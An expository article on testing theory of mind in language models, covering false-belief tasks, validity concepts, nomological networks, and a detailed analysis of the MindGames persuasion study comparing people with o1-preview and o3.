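# Generalising from controlled tests of social reasoning in language models

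## How social reasoning in language models is tested

Social reasoning means working out what other people believe, want and intend, and what they will do as a result. Psychologists have tested it in children since the early 1980s. More recently, researchers have given similar tests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The tests tend to use artificial settings, such as stories written to a pattern, partners that follow a program, or a few fixed answers. These settings make tests precise and inexpensive to run, but they also limit what anyone can conclude from the scores.

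Social reasoning depends on what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to explain, predict or influence behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and other mental states to whoever is behaving. Leslie (1994) credits the term to David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who introduced it in 1978. The word "theory" fits because an observer cannot see a belief and has to infer it from what a person says and does.

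The question matters in practice because language models already work as tutors, companions and agents (programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf). In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe models that assist people in medicine, logistics and finance, and others that interact mainly with one another. According to *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025), a model with a poor grasp of other minds might miss the perspective of a user who means harm, or overlook how its decisions affect people with goals of their own.

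In 2023 Bubeck and colleagues concluded from test results that GPT-4 had a very advanced theory of mind, which others soon disputed. *Rethinking Theory of Mind Benchmarks for LLMs* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists this conclusion among the "bold claims" that rest on tests written for humans. Evidence from models is needed to show that their test scores predict how they behave. The inference looks natural because a similar link holds for people. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a large body of work that links stronger theory of mind in humans to cooperation and social competence.

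### The false-belief task

The best-known test of theory of mind is a story about two girls. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The test question is where Sally will look for her marble when she comes back.

The right answer is the basket. A child who hears the story knows that the marble is in the box, and would say "the box" if he could answer only from his own knowledge. On the standard reading, to say "the basket" he has to set aside what he knows and answer from Sally's false belief, so psychologists take a right answer to show that he understands that beliefs can be false. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* (Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues, 2021) reports that across hundreds of replications three-year-olds consistently give the wrong answer, and that children tend to give the right one by about four and a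 half to five. Experimenters usually add memory checks. Ghrear and colleagues excluded every trial in which the child had forgotten where the object started, because a wrong answer could have come from forgetting.

A right answer can also come from a shortcut, a cue or rule that produces it without the reasoning the researcher wants to measure. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, give the simplest example, the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. Following this rule leads to the basket without any reasoning about belief. Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, discuss another shortcut, the rule that someone who did not see the marble move does not know where it is and will therefore go to the wrong place. The story has only two containers, so the wrong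 place is the basket.

Psychologists use control versions of a task to try to detect shortcuts. In the true-belief version, Sally watches the marble move, so the right answer becomes the box, and a child who always names the first container fails. The "last saw" rule gives the right answer in both versions, so this control cannot detect it. Many children who have just learned to pass the false-belief task start to fail the true-belief one, which led some psychologists to suspect that they had been using the rule about not seeing. Schidelko and Rakoczy tested 165 children aged four to seven and found that the failures disappeared when they adapted the true-belief task, even in conditions where the rule predicts failure. They attribute the original failures to the oddness of the question, because a child who has seen Sally watch the move wonders why anyone would ask.

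For children, the standard interpretation has survived a serious challenge. None of this evidence carries over to language models, which may answer "basket" through a process that no child uses. Wang and colleagues note that decades-old tasks may well be in the models' training data, along with the answers. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, draw a comparison with the mirror test, in which an animal that sees its reflection and touches a mark on its own forehead counts as recognising itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its sensors detect a red dot, and the robot would pass the test without recognising itself.

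### Spectator tests and interactive tests

The Sally story is a spectator test. The model reads about characters and answers questions, but its answers don't affect them. In an interactive test, the model acts on or talks with another agent, and researchers score the outcome.

Moore and colleagues define planning theory of mind as the ability to use a causal understanding of another's mental states to plan actions that change them. In their example, a model has to persuade someone to take up a vegan diet. The person may care about animal welfare, worry about the environment, or spend a lot of time cooking. A good persuader finds out which, works out how a given argument would affect that person's beliefs, and only then makes it. Moore and colleagues measured this ability with a game in which the model must persuade a partner to favour one of three policy proposals.

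Spectator tests are far more common. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 21 papers on theory of mind in language models. Twelve of those papers treated the model as a passive observer and three treated it as an active agent. The practice comes from psychology, where a review of 23 classic measures for humans found that 17 treated the person tested as an observer.

A model that scores well on questions about characters in a story may not do as well in a conversation. According to *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), one reason is that a story supplies the facts its reader needs, such as that Sally left the room and Anne moved the marble, while in a conversation the model may not have such facts. For example, a user who has misread a letter from the bank won't mention the mistake, so the model must ask the right question or guess.

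### Three simplifications and what they buy

Researchers who build these tests simplify the social world in three main ways. They generate stories or games from templates, they replace the human partner with a programmed one, and they restrict the answers or moves to a short list. A test may use one or more of these simplifications.

A template is a fixed plot or game structure with slots to fill. The Sally story becomes a template when the names, the object and the containers are slots. Twenty names, thirty objects and ten containers give 20 × 19 × 30 × 10 × 9 combinations, or just over a million stories, with little effort. Each filled-in setting is a scenario, and each scored question about it is an item. The program that fills the slots can also write the answer key, because the right answer in the false-belief version is always the container where the object started. Wang and colleagues,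 for example, describe a 2019 data set inspired by the Sally–Anne task that has more than 1,000 distinct stories and questions.

Templates also help rule out other explanations for a model's answers. A model might answer "basket" only because marbles and baskets appear together in its training text, and filling the template's slots at random will reveal this. The researcher can also change a single detail, such as whether Sally watches the move, and keep every other word the same. However, all the stories from one template share a plot, so a shortcut that works on one may work on all of them.

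Some tests use programmed partners because it is hard to tell why a model has persuaded a real person. Studies have found that language models shift people's views on policy and on conspiracy theories, but Moore and colleagues argue that such results are poor evidence of theory of mind, because a model can succeed with memorised arguments, stock rhetoric or a fact that the listener happened not to know. They therefore programmed the target, the agent whose beliefs or choices the tested model must understand or influence, to be what they call naively rational. Such a target always picks its best option given what it knows, and accepts everything disclosed to it as true.

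For example, such a target might be choosing between two cafés. It wants quiet and believes that the Anchor is quieter than the Bell. If it learns that the Anchor has a brass band tonight, it switches to the Bell. Compliments and appeals to what everyone else is doing don't change its choice. Because the target follows a rule, the researcher can work out before the game begins which disclosures will succeed, and a program can score the result. Researchers don't have to recruit or pay participants, and rhetoric can't explain success.

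An option set is the fixed list of answers, choices or moves that a test allows, and a small one makes scoring very easy. In the standard format, which Gong and colleagues write out formally, the model gets a story, a question and a list of candidate answers, exactly one of them correct. It selects the answer it rates most probable, and its accuracy is the proportion of items it answers correctly. A free answer such as "the basket, unless Anne owns up" would need a judge, and judges disagree. The list also fixes a chance baseline, the score expected from a stated strategy that uses no knowledge of the target's mind. For blind guessing, the baseline is 50 per cent with a basket and a box, and 25 per cent with four containers, the number Ghrear and colleagues used.

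### Internal, external and construct validity

The same test can support one conclusion well and another badly, so whether a simplification does harm depends on the conclusion being drawn. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, insist that validity is a property of inferences, not of designs or methods.

Internal validity is how confidently a researcher can attribute a result to the factor that the test manipulates. A child who fails the Sally story may be unable to reason about beliefs, or may simply find the story hard to follow. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a version that Debbie Zaitchik devised in 1990, which separates these two explanations. Sally puts a ball in the basket and takes a Polaroid photograph of it, then Anne moves the ball, and the child is asked where the ball will be in the picture.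 This story is about as difficult as the original, but it involves an out-of-date photograph instead of an out-of-date belief. If a group of children does well on the photograph story and badly on the original, the difficulty of the story no longer explains the gap.

External validity is how far a result holds for other situations, partners and formats. Gong and colleagues took four techniques that raise scores on story tests of theory of mind, two that change the prompt and two that retrain the model, and applied them to two older models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. They then tested the models in simulated conversations. On tasks with a definite goal, such as mathematics, coding and editing documents, no technique produced a statistically significant gain. GPT-4o's overall accuracy on one set of problems rose from 83.18 per cent to at most 83.43 per cent. In counselling and emotional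 support, GPT-4o improved on most measures, but retraining made Llama worse on some, including ethics. When 100 people chatted with the different versions and ranked the replies, they showed no reliable preference.

Construct validity is how well a test score supports claims about the ability that the test's makers say it measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a construct as a quantity that cannot be measured directly, as height can. Theory of mind is a construct. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) lists several signs of good construct validity, including that a test covers all the important aspects of the ability and that its results agree with those of similar tests.

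Ghrear and colleagues gave 230 children aged three to six a version of the Sally–Anne task with four boxes. In half the trials they told the child where the object had gone, as in the classic story, and in the other half they said only that someone had moved it. When they did not know the new location, three-year-olds did significantly better, and as well as five- and six-year-olds. The classic score therefore seems to reflect, in part, how well children can ignore their own knowledge. This evidence is weakened by the fact that children who do not know where the object went can answer correctly by pointing to the only box they know it was in. Still, the task evidently measures something besides belief reasoning.

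Many tests also cover only part of social reasoning. Wang and colleagues report that 75.5 per cent of 220 theory-of-mind measures for young children test only beliefs, leaving out emotions, desires and intentions. Models can also do well on one kind of test and poorly on another. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which most models correctly inferred what the characters in a story knew or believed, but often failed to predict what those characters would do next.

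In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963), Campbell and Stanley called internal validity the minimum needed to interpret any experiment. They also warned that internal and external validity are "frequently at odds", because a feature that raises one may lower the other.

Suppose a researcher wants to measure how much it helps a tutoring model to be told each pupil's misconception. The model teaches two groups of real pupils and receives a note of each pupil's misconception for only one group. It corrects 70 per cent of misconceptions when it has this information and 30 per cent when it does not. But half the pupils in the second group reveal their misconception in conversation, so the success rate in that group rises to 50 per cent and the gap between the groups shrinks from 40 percentage points to 20. The researcher cannot tell from the scores whether the information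 makes little difference or whether pupils in the second group revealed it to the model.

A programmed pupil fixes this problem. It holds one misconception, never volunteers it, and gives it up only when the model states the fact that contradicts it. If the model's success rates stay the same, the gap returns to 40 points, and the researcher can attribute all of it to what the model knew. But a school that bought the notes because of that figure would see a smaller gain. If half its pupils reveal their misconceptions unprompted, the notes add only 20 points, and perhaps less, since real pupils also get bored, bluff, and cling to a mistake after hearing the fact that refutes it.

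## Stating the claim the test is meant to support

The test was sound, but the school that bought the tutoring notes mistakenly applied a figure for programmed pupils to its own pupils. An evaluator can prevent such mistakes by writing down, before running the test, the exact claim the score must support.

### Six claims, from weakest to strongest

Suppose a model reads 100 false-belief stories built from the Sally template and names the right container in 90 of them. Evaluators draw claims of very different strength from results like this one:

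1. The model answered 90 of these 100 items correctly.
2. The model answers about 90 per cent of stories of this kind correctly.
3. The model can reason about false beliefs.
4. The model cannot reason about false beliefs (said of a model that scored badly).
5. The model takes people's false beliefs into account when it talks with them.
6. The model will do so in the product that a company builds on it.

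A claim about the score needs only a correct answer key, but to generalise to "stories of this kind", the evaluator must define the kind and show that the 100 items are a fair sample of it. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, call this content validity, which the tester establishes by defining a universe of items and sampling from it systematically. If all 100 stories came from one template, the universe is only the stories that template can produce, and the evaluator cannot claim that the model answers 90 per cent of false-belief stories correctly.

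The claim that a model can reason about false beliefs is about an ability, so it covers situations unlike any in the test. The claim that it cannot is even stronger, because it rules out success under every fair way of asking, including ways nobody has tried.

In conversation, a model also has to act on what it infers. It may correctly predict what someone will do (literal theory of mind) but fail to adapt to that person (functional theory of mind). Deployment adds the company's own instructions, users with purposes no experimenter thought of, and updates that replace the tested model.

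The order is only rough, because a claim about behaviour doesn't imply the claim about ability. A phone company can measure directly whether its chatbot's customers end up on the right tariff, without testing the chatbot for theory of mind.

### Matching answers and matching computations

The claim that a model "has" theory of mind is ambiguous, and Hu and colleagues trace much of the disagreement about language models to this ambiguity. They treat theory of mind as a function *f* that takes an observed action *A* and returns a mental state *M*. For example, a person sees Sally walk to the basket (*A*) and infers that she believes the marble is there (*M*). A model given the same action returns its own inference *M′* using its own function *f′*. Researchers interested in behaviour matching check whether *M′* = *M*, while those interested in computation matching want to know whether *f′* =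 *f*. Some people also require the shared function to be a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, which the observer uses to infer the belief from the action. A model that meets this narrowest standard also meets the other two, but the reverse is not true.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with multiplication. A program that stores the product of every pair of numbers up to 1,000 gives the same answers as a person within that range. But it only looks them up, so it cannot answer 1,001 × 7.

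A robot that raises its arm at a red dot can match a child's behaviour in front of a mirror. Hu and colleagues point out that this need not mean either that the robot recognises itself or that the mirror test is invalid for people, since the test may still work well on children. Kosinski presented the same choice for language models in 2024. He reported that GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of a set of false-belief tasks, about the level of six-year-old children, and suggested that either theory of mind had emerged spontaneously in language models or the classic tasks do not measure it in humans. The mirror example suggests a third possibility, that the tasks measure theory of mind in humans but GPT-4 solved them some other way.

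On this account, both sides of the dispute may be right. Most of the favourable findings concern matching answers, while most of the unfavourable ones come from altered stories that researchers wrote to expose a different computation. Hu and colleagues prefer to study the computation, partly because nobody could list all the behaviour that theory of mind makes possible. Researchers can test for it indirectly by checking whether a model applies a principle to new situations. In the AGENT benchmark of 2021, for example, a model might learn from scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking round a pit, and then be tested on scenes in which the short way leads through a hole in a barrier.

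Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, is more doubtful. He finds it unclear what it would mean for a model to have theory of mind as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in the ways we associate with it in people. Researchers have found mechanisms inside models for narrow tasks such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge, but he sees no robust mapping yet between mechanisms and complex abilities. An evaluator who claims that a model reasons as people do therefore needs strong evidence. The claim that a model's answers match people's over a stated range of situations is much easier to defend.

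### What an artificial experiment can show

If the range of situations matters this much, a test about marbles and boxes may seem too narrow to be useful. Psychologists had faced the same complaint about their laboratory experiments for years before Douglas Mook answered it in 1983.

Mook argues that many experiments are meant to test a theory, not to estimate how often something happens in ordinary life. A theory implies that a certain result will appear under certain conditions, and the experimenter can create those conditions in a laboratory, however strange they look. If the result doesn't appear, that is evidence against the theory, and if it does, the theory has survived a test. The experimenter doesn't assume that the laboratory resembles the world. Only the theory, if anything, is carried over to the world, so "life isn't like that" is no objection to this sort of experiment. Mook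 adds that an artificial finding can be interesting simply because it shows what can occur, even if it rarely does.

Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, thinks that Mook may have conceded too much, because an observation that doesn't resemble ordinary life can be better evidence than one that does. In Chow's example, someone finds a freeway wet and wonders whether it rained or somebody washed the road. Wet leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree are better evidence of rain than wet streets in a nearby town, even though the streets are more like the freeway, because somebody may have washed the streets too.

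The same reasoning applies to Sally. In the usual story, tracking beliefs and following the "last saw" rule both give the basket as the answer. If Anne phones Sally to say that the marble is in the box, Sally now believes it is there, but the rule still gives the basket. Such a call is unusual, but adding it to the story distinguishes a model that tracks beliefs from one that follows the rule.

Mook's argument supports the claim that a model can do something. Claims about a score, or about stories of one kind, don't need this support because they don't go beyond the test. The argument doesn't support the claim that a model cannot do something, since an effect that is missing from one laboratory may appear in another. Nor does it support claims about conversations with people or about deployment, which concern what does happen. According to *unjustified generalization*, many social psychology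 experiments show that X can cause Y under tight control, but their design cannot show how much of Y in the world is due to X. One example is stereotype threat, the idea that people do worse on a test when they fear confirming a bad stereotype about their group. The effect appears to shrink as the studies more closely resemble real high-stakes exams. Mook's defence holds when the researcher is interested in the mechanism itself, but the reason for a study is often a real-world problem. A paper that opens with AI tutors and companions and then reports only results on Sally stories has the same weakness.

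### Why success and failure are not symmetrical

One convincing demonstration is enough to show that a model can do something, whereas showing that it cannot requires failure under every fair test. Showing that it can is still hard in practice, because a success is often weaker evidence than it first appears.

Hu and colleagues imagine a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is out. A model may answer that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually in kitchens. They also warn of "training away", in which a company updates its model on the items the model failed. The model then gets those items right, much as the multiplication program would if someone added a row to its table. Fresh items help only until the next update, so Hu and colleagues recommend testing openly available models that nobody can change between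 tests.

Failures can mislead as well. In one standard story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and Sam, who can't see inside, reads the label. The right answer is that she believes the bag contains chocolate. In 2023 Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 and several other models of the time still answered "chocolate". Van Duijn and colleagues treat such results as a problem of construct validity for the original test. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes research that traces many of these errors to a poor grasp of the physical world rather than to trouble representing beliefs, because a model that learned only from text has never seen a transparent bag. These readings are compatible. Failure on the altered story removes most of the evidence from the earlier success, but it doesn't prove that the models can't represent beliefs.

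Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which people also did worse on the altered stories, though still significantly better than the models. An evaluator who assumes that people would score 100 per cent will exaggerate the gap between people and models.

A model can also fail an item because of its wording. In another item that Hu and colleagues examine, a hard drive holds audio files but its label, "confusingly", reads "video files". The engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label, and the intended answer is that she believes the boss. But a model trained to be cooperative may take "confusingly" as a hint that somebody is about to be confused, and answer accordingly. Longer stories and larger casts add a memory load unrelated to belief. Cronbach and Meehl saw the same difficulty in tests for humans, where low mathematics scores don't show weak mathematical ability if the students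 misread the questions.

A control item can often clarify how to interpret the model's answer. Before asking what Sam believes, the evaluator can ask whether she can see what is in the transparent bag. If the model says no, its answer about her belief reveals little about its ability to reason about beliefs. If it says yes and still answers "chocolate", the error is much harder to attribute to a misunderstanding of what she can see.

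These precautions matter because negative verdicts are common. According to *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026), most researchers have reached sceptical conclusions about theory of mind in language models. One of the studies it cites for this found fault with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. That result is no evidence that a model released in late 2026 lacks the ability. Anyone who writes that a model "cannot" do something should name the model, its version and the prompting methods that failed.

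### Validity as an argument

Psychologists and educational researchers have long had to justify drawing conclusions from test scores. In an approach that Samuel Messick proposed in 1989 and Michael Kane later refined, the tester writes out every inference between the answers and the conclusion, along with its assumptions, and then checks whether each one is plausible.

The tutoring purchase involved all four kinds of inference in Kane's scheme. The school assumed that the program had correctly scored which misconceptions the model removed (scoring), that the model would do as well with other programmed pupils of the same type (generalisation), that the benefit would be as large with real children (extrapolation), and that a benefit of that size justified the price (decision). The argument failed at extrapolation, so better scoring or more programmed pupils would not have repaired it.

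Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that "validity" now covers two incompatible things: support for what a score means and support for a particular use of it. A test could measure false-belief reasoning perfectly and still be a poor basis for buying a tutor, for instance if pupils in that school mostly struggle with attendance. An evaluator can argue for the meaning of the score first and for the purchase separately.

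Freiesleben has a different complaint. The argument-based approach focuses on what people infer from a score, but it offers little help in saying what the score measures. That matters a great deal for theory of mind, though hardly at all for something as observable as the number of misconceptions a model corrects. Kane himself accepted that claims about theoretical constructs usually need a further foundation.

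### Nomological networks

Cronbach and Meehl proposed such a foundation in 1955. They argued that saying what a construct is means stating the laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. They called this system of laws a nomological network, and they required at least some of the laws to involve observations.

They give the example of a test that may measure proneness to anxiety. Students' scores correlate .45 with their fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense they are, and .68 with an established anxiety scale (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). If the test really measured academic ambition, as a sceptic might suggest, the scores should also be related to social class and career aims, but they are not.

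Correlations can also give a rough estimate of how much of a score reflects the construct. Suppose that creativity, by definition, has nothing to do with knowledge of arithmetic, but a creativity test correlates .40 with an arithmetic test. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, so at least .40² = 16 per cent of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant to creativity, and creativity accounts for at most 84 per cent. If the creativity test also correlates .60 with a laboratory problem that requires creativity, a tentative lower limit is .60² = 36 per cent.

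Freiesleben wants researchers to apply this method to language models, and to draw up the network before they write a benchmark, the standard set of items used to compare models. They would then test each narrow task in the network, check whether scores across many models are related as expected, and revise the tests or the network if they are not. He works through the example of reasoning. For theory of mind, a small network might contain the expectation that models with high scores on Sally stories also do well on belief questions in a quite different format, and are better at spotting a real user's misunderstanding. It should also include an ability that the scores should not correlate with, such as arithmetic. Larger and newer language models tend to do better at almost everything, so the evaluator would have to allow for general ability before interpreting a correlation.

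One objection is that nobody will do all this. Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* reports that few researchers followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with such networks, so the validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown. AI researchers have even less time, because their models go out of date within months. The networks also rely on many theoretical assumptions, most of them about human minds. Denny Borsboom, who holds that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and causes the scores, has argued that correlations, however large, are never enough to establish validity.

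To the objection about effort, Freiesleben replies that psychologists struggle to test the same people on many constructs, whereas running extra tasks on the same model is easy. He is right that running them is easy, but good tasks still take time to write, and a test with human partners needs new sessions for every new model. To the objection about theory, he answers that a human network is only a starting point, which researchers may revise, and that it keeps technical terms close to what readers will take them to mean. Cronbach and Meehl add that even a vague and incomplete network gives a construct some meaning. Researchers who do without a network still rely on theory, since anyone who credits a model with theory of mind already expects it to do other things well. To Borsboom's objection, Freiesleben answers that a real cause would produce systematic correlations among its effects, so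 their absence would still count against the claim.

A failed prediction doesn't show whether the test or the theory is at fault. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because methods for validating benchmarks are still immature. But if researchers always blamed the benchmark, no failed prediction could count against a theory. Cronbach and Meehl set a limit by holding that a researcher whose predictions keep failing can no longer claim that the test measures the construct.

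An evaluator who wants to put "theory of mind" in a paper's title could start by writing down, before the test, two or three relations they expect to find, at least one of which could turn out to be false. This step isn't needed for reporting only a score or performance on one kind of story.

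## A running example: persuading a programmed target

In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) compared people and language models on a persuasion game called MindGames. They wanted to measure planning theory of mind, a concept from Ho, Saxe and Cushman's *Planning with Theory of Mind* (2022). The game uses all three simplifications: a template generates the games, a program plays the partner, and only nine facts and three choices count. The team registered seven predictions before the comparison, and five came true. The main result changed when they replaced the program with people in a February 2026 follow-up.

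### The rules

The persuader is a person or a language model, and the target is a program. The target must choose one of three proposals, A, B or C, and the persuader tries to make it choose a particular one, say A. Each proposal has an effect on each of three attributes, which it can raise, lower or leave unchanged. In a scenario about AI policy, the attributes are safety, development speed and public trust.

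Three proposals and three attributes make nine facts. The persuader knows all nine, but the target starts with only five. The persuader writes eight messages of up to 300 characters in its own words, and may disclose as many true facts as it likes. The target follows these rules:

- It answers direct questions about what it knows and what it likes, truthfully, and volunteers nothing.
- It believes every fact that the persuader discloses, and repeats it back.
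- It chooses the proposal with the highest value, given the facts it knows.
- If two or more proposals tie for first place, it keeps its earlier choice.
- If a message neither discloses a fact nor asks a question, it gives a stock reply that begins "I am a perfectly rational agent".

The value of a proposal *p* is a simple sum:

V(p) = Σ v(a) × u(p, a)

Here v(a) is +1 if the target likes attribute *a*, −1 if it dislikes it and 0 if it is indifferent. Similarly, u(p, a) is +1 if the proposal raises that attribute, −1 if it lowers it and 0 if it leaves it unchanged. The sum covers only the facts that the target knows, so an unknown effect counts as zero.

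Persuaders write freely, so GPT-4o labels the facts and questions in each message, and the program uses the labels to pick a scripted reply. For the follow-up, Moore and colleagues checked these labels against one human rater's on 74 messages. The two agreed on whether a message contained a question in 95 per cent of cases, and on whether it contained a disclosure in 89 per cent. GPT-4o missed 8 of the 34 messages in which the rater found a disclosure. A persuader can recover from such a miss, because the target repeats only the facts it has registered, but doing so takes another message.

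The game has two conditions. In REVEALED, the persuader's screen or prompt shows what the target likes and which facts it knows, and one well-chosen message is enough to win. In HIDDEN, this information is missing and the persuader has to ask for it. In both conditions, persuaders read in their instructions that the other player may not know everything about the proposals and may have any set of preferences.

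### One game with numbers

The following game adds details to an example from the follow-up. The persuader wants A. The target likes safety, speed and trust, so each is worth +1.

| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no effect | raises (hidden from target) | no effect |
| B | no effect | raises (hidden from target) | raises (hidden from target) |
| C | lowers (hidden from target) | raises | no effect |

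At the start, the target has no information about good or bad effects of A or B, so it values both at 0. It has the information that C raises speed, so it values C at 1 and chooses it. The next table gives the values after different disclosures.

| Facts disclosed | A | B | C | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A raises speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | C (tie) |
| C lowers safety | 0 | 0 | 0 | C (tie) |
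| A raises speed, C lowers safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four hidden facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

To move the target to A, the persuader has to praise A, criticise C and say nothing about B. Praising A alone only ties it with C, so the target keeps its earlier choice. Criticising C alone isn't enough either. If the persuader mentions one of B's strengths after the target has moved to A, the two tie and the target stays with A. But if the target hears that B raises speed and then that C lowers safety, it moves to B. Learning that A raises speed then only ties A with B, so the target stays with B. Once the target knows everything, B wins by a point and the persuader can't change that.

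A persuader in REVEALED can work all this out before it writes anything. In HIDDEN, it doesn't know that the target likes speed. If the target disliked speed, the fact that A raises it would count against A. The persuader also doesn't know which facts the target already knows. It would learn both things by asking "Which attributes do you like?" and "What do you know about the proposals?"

In every game, the target starts out preferring one proposal, would choose a second if it knew everything, and moves to a third, the persuader's favourite, if it learns only two particular facts. Three proposals are needed because, with only two, a persuader whose favourite was also the best choice under full information could win by disclosing everything, without thinking about the target at all. The researchers used three attributes because two would have allowed only 56 different games, whereas three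 allow tens of thousands. They had a program generate 10,000 games and drew 100 at random.

A persuader can still occasionally win by luck. The researchers estimated that a persuader disclosing facts at random would win at most 7.5 per cent of games, and they rounded this up to 10 per cent for their tests.

### Who played

The human persuaders were 124 people in the United States, recruited through the research platform Prolific. Each played up to five games, one per scenario: AI policy, the development of the Moon, ocean energy, education, and meat in school lunches. They earned an extra dollar for every success and learned only afterwards what kind of partner they had faced. The final data contain 202 games in HIDDEN and 199 in REVEALED. Because of an error, the team had to rerun REVEALED later, so a difference between the two human scores could partly reflect differences between the people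 who signed up at each time.

Each language model played 200 games per condition, 40 in each scenario. The models received the same instructions as the people, plus a request to write a short plan before each message. They saw no earlier games, so they couldn't learn from one game to the next as a person could.

Moore and colleagues based their predictions on o1-preview, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. Reasoning models generate a long chain of intermediate text before they answer. The follow-up used the April 2025 version of o1-preview's successor, o3, and recruited no new people for this experiment, so the human scores in both comparisons come from the same 124 players.

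### What people and models scored

| Persuader | HIDDEN | REVEALED |
|---|---|---|
| People | 29% | 22% |
| o1-preview | 10–20% (reports differ) | 78% |
| o3 | 6% | 65% |

People did better than both models in HIDDEN but much worse in REVEALED. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, won about 70 per cent of its games in REVEALED. GPT-4o and two Llama models, which don't reason at length before answering, won 20 per cent or less. In HIDDEN, all four did about as badly as o1-preview. Reasoning at length therefore seems to help a model choose the right facts once it knows what is in the target's mind, but not to help it find that out.

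Individual scores varied widely around the human average of 29 per cent. Some people never persuaded the target, while others did so in every game they played. The average therefore combines people who had worked out the game with people who had not, and few individuals scored near it.

The HIDDEN score for o1-preview is uncertain because the 2025 paper gives inconsistent figures. It reports that people scored 11 points higher than the model, which implies a model score of 18 per cent. It also reports that the model gained 68 points from HIDDEN to REVEALED, which implies 10 per cent, and a later passage gives the score as 20 per cent. Of these, 18 per cent best fits the reported comparison with people, in which the two scores are 2.75 standard errors apart. A simple recalculation puts the gap at about 2.6 standard errors if the model scored 18 per cent and more than 4 if it scored 10 per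 cent.

The discrepancy matters because the claim that o1-preview did no better than chance depends on it. The model won 36 of 200 games (18 per cent), whereas a 10 per cent baseline predicts 20. A simple test would show a clear difference, but the paper's test, which allowed for differences between scenarios, did not (p = 0.133). The paper's project page, *Mind Games*, says that o1 did "decently well" in HIDDEN even though it very rarely asked about the target's mental states.

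The result for o3 is easier to interpret. The model won 6 per cent of its games, about 12 of 200, which is no evidence of skill. Moore and colleagues described such performance as "below chance" in an earlier abstract, but the difference from the 10 per cent expected by chance was not statistically significant (p = 0.078), so the later wording, "no better than chance", is safer.

### What persuaders asked and disclosed

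The messages suggest why the models lost in HIDDEN. In their first message, people disclosed half a fact on average, while o1-preview disclosed 2.3. People also asked more over the whole game. They asked about everything the target knew and liked in roughly 40 per cent of games, while no model did so in more than 23 per cent. This measure is loose for both people and models, since it counts "What is your top choice?" as a question about everything.

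People also made better use of the conversation. None had won after one message, but 20 per cent had by the third and 29 per cent by the eighth. The models' success rate was about the same however many messages they had sent. In about an eighth of its HIDDEN games, o1-preview disclosed so much that it could no longer win, which it almost never did in REVEALED. Since it lost at least 80 per cent of its HIDDEN games, most of the losses must have had another cause, such as disclosing the wrong facts.

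The follow-up has averages per game for people and o3:

| Persuader and condition | Questions | Disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| People, HIDDEN | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| o3, HIDDEN | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| People, REVEALED | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| o3, REVEALED | 3.3 | 4.0 |

In 2025 the researchers attributed the models' failure to not asking questions. That explanation fits o3 less well, because o3 asked 4.7 questions per game and still won almost no games. It also disclosed about twice as many facts as people did, and any fact it disclosed before hearing the target's answers was a guess about what would persuade the target.

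Moore and colleagues print one losing game in which o3 opened with four facts, two of which praised A for raising speed and trust. o3 didn't ask how the target felt about speed and trust until its fourth message, and then learned that the target disliked both. It next argued that A's effect on safety was about three times as large as the other effects, although effects in the game don't vary in size. The target kept its choice.

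The researchers also argue that o3's behaviour changed less between conditions than people's did, as if it were not very sensitive to what it knew about the target. The averages support this only for questions. People asked 2.7 fewer when the answers were already on the screen, and o3 asked 1.4 fewer. O3's disclosures changed more than people's did, with o3 making 1.3 fewer in REVEALED and people making almost the same number in both conditions.

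### From the scores to theory of mind

Moore and colleagues treat a score above chance in HIDDEN as a signature of planning theory of mind. In 2025 they concluded that the ability "appears cleanly present in humans and absent in LLMs". The follow-up says only that o3 shows no evidence of it. To explain the difference, they propose that people have a causal model of the target, in which beliefs and desires produce choices, whereas o3 relies on associations. Associations are enough in REVEALED because the persuader can match the preferences it is shown with the facts it has. In HIDDEN, it must also notice that it doesn't yet know enough about the target.

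The comparison between conditions is the best part of the argument. REVEALED is a control for this game, as the photograph story is for the Sally task. It keeps most of the difficulty but removes the part the test is supposed to measure. A model that wins 65 per cent of its games in REVEALED evidently understands the rules and can do the calculations. It is also willing to withhold facts, so a reluctance to mislead the target can't explain its failure in HIDDEN.

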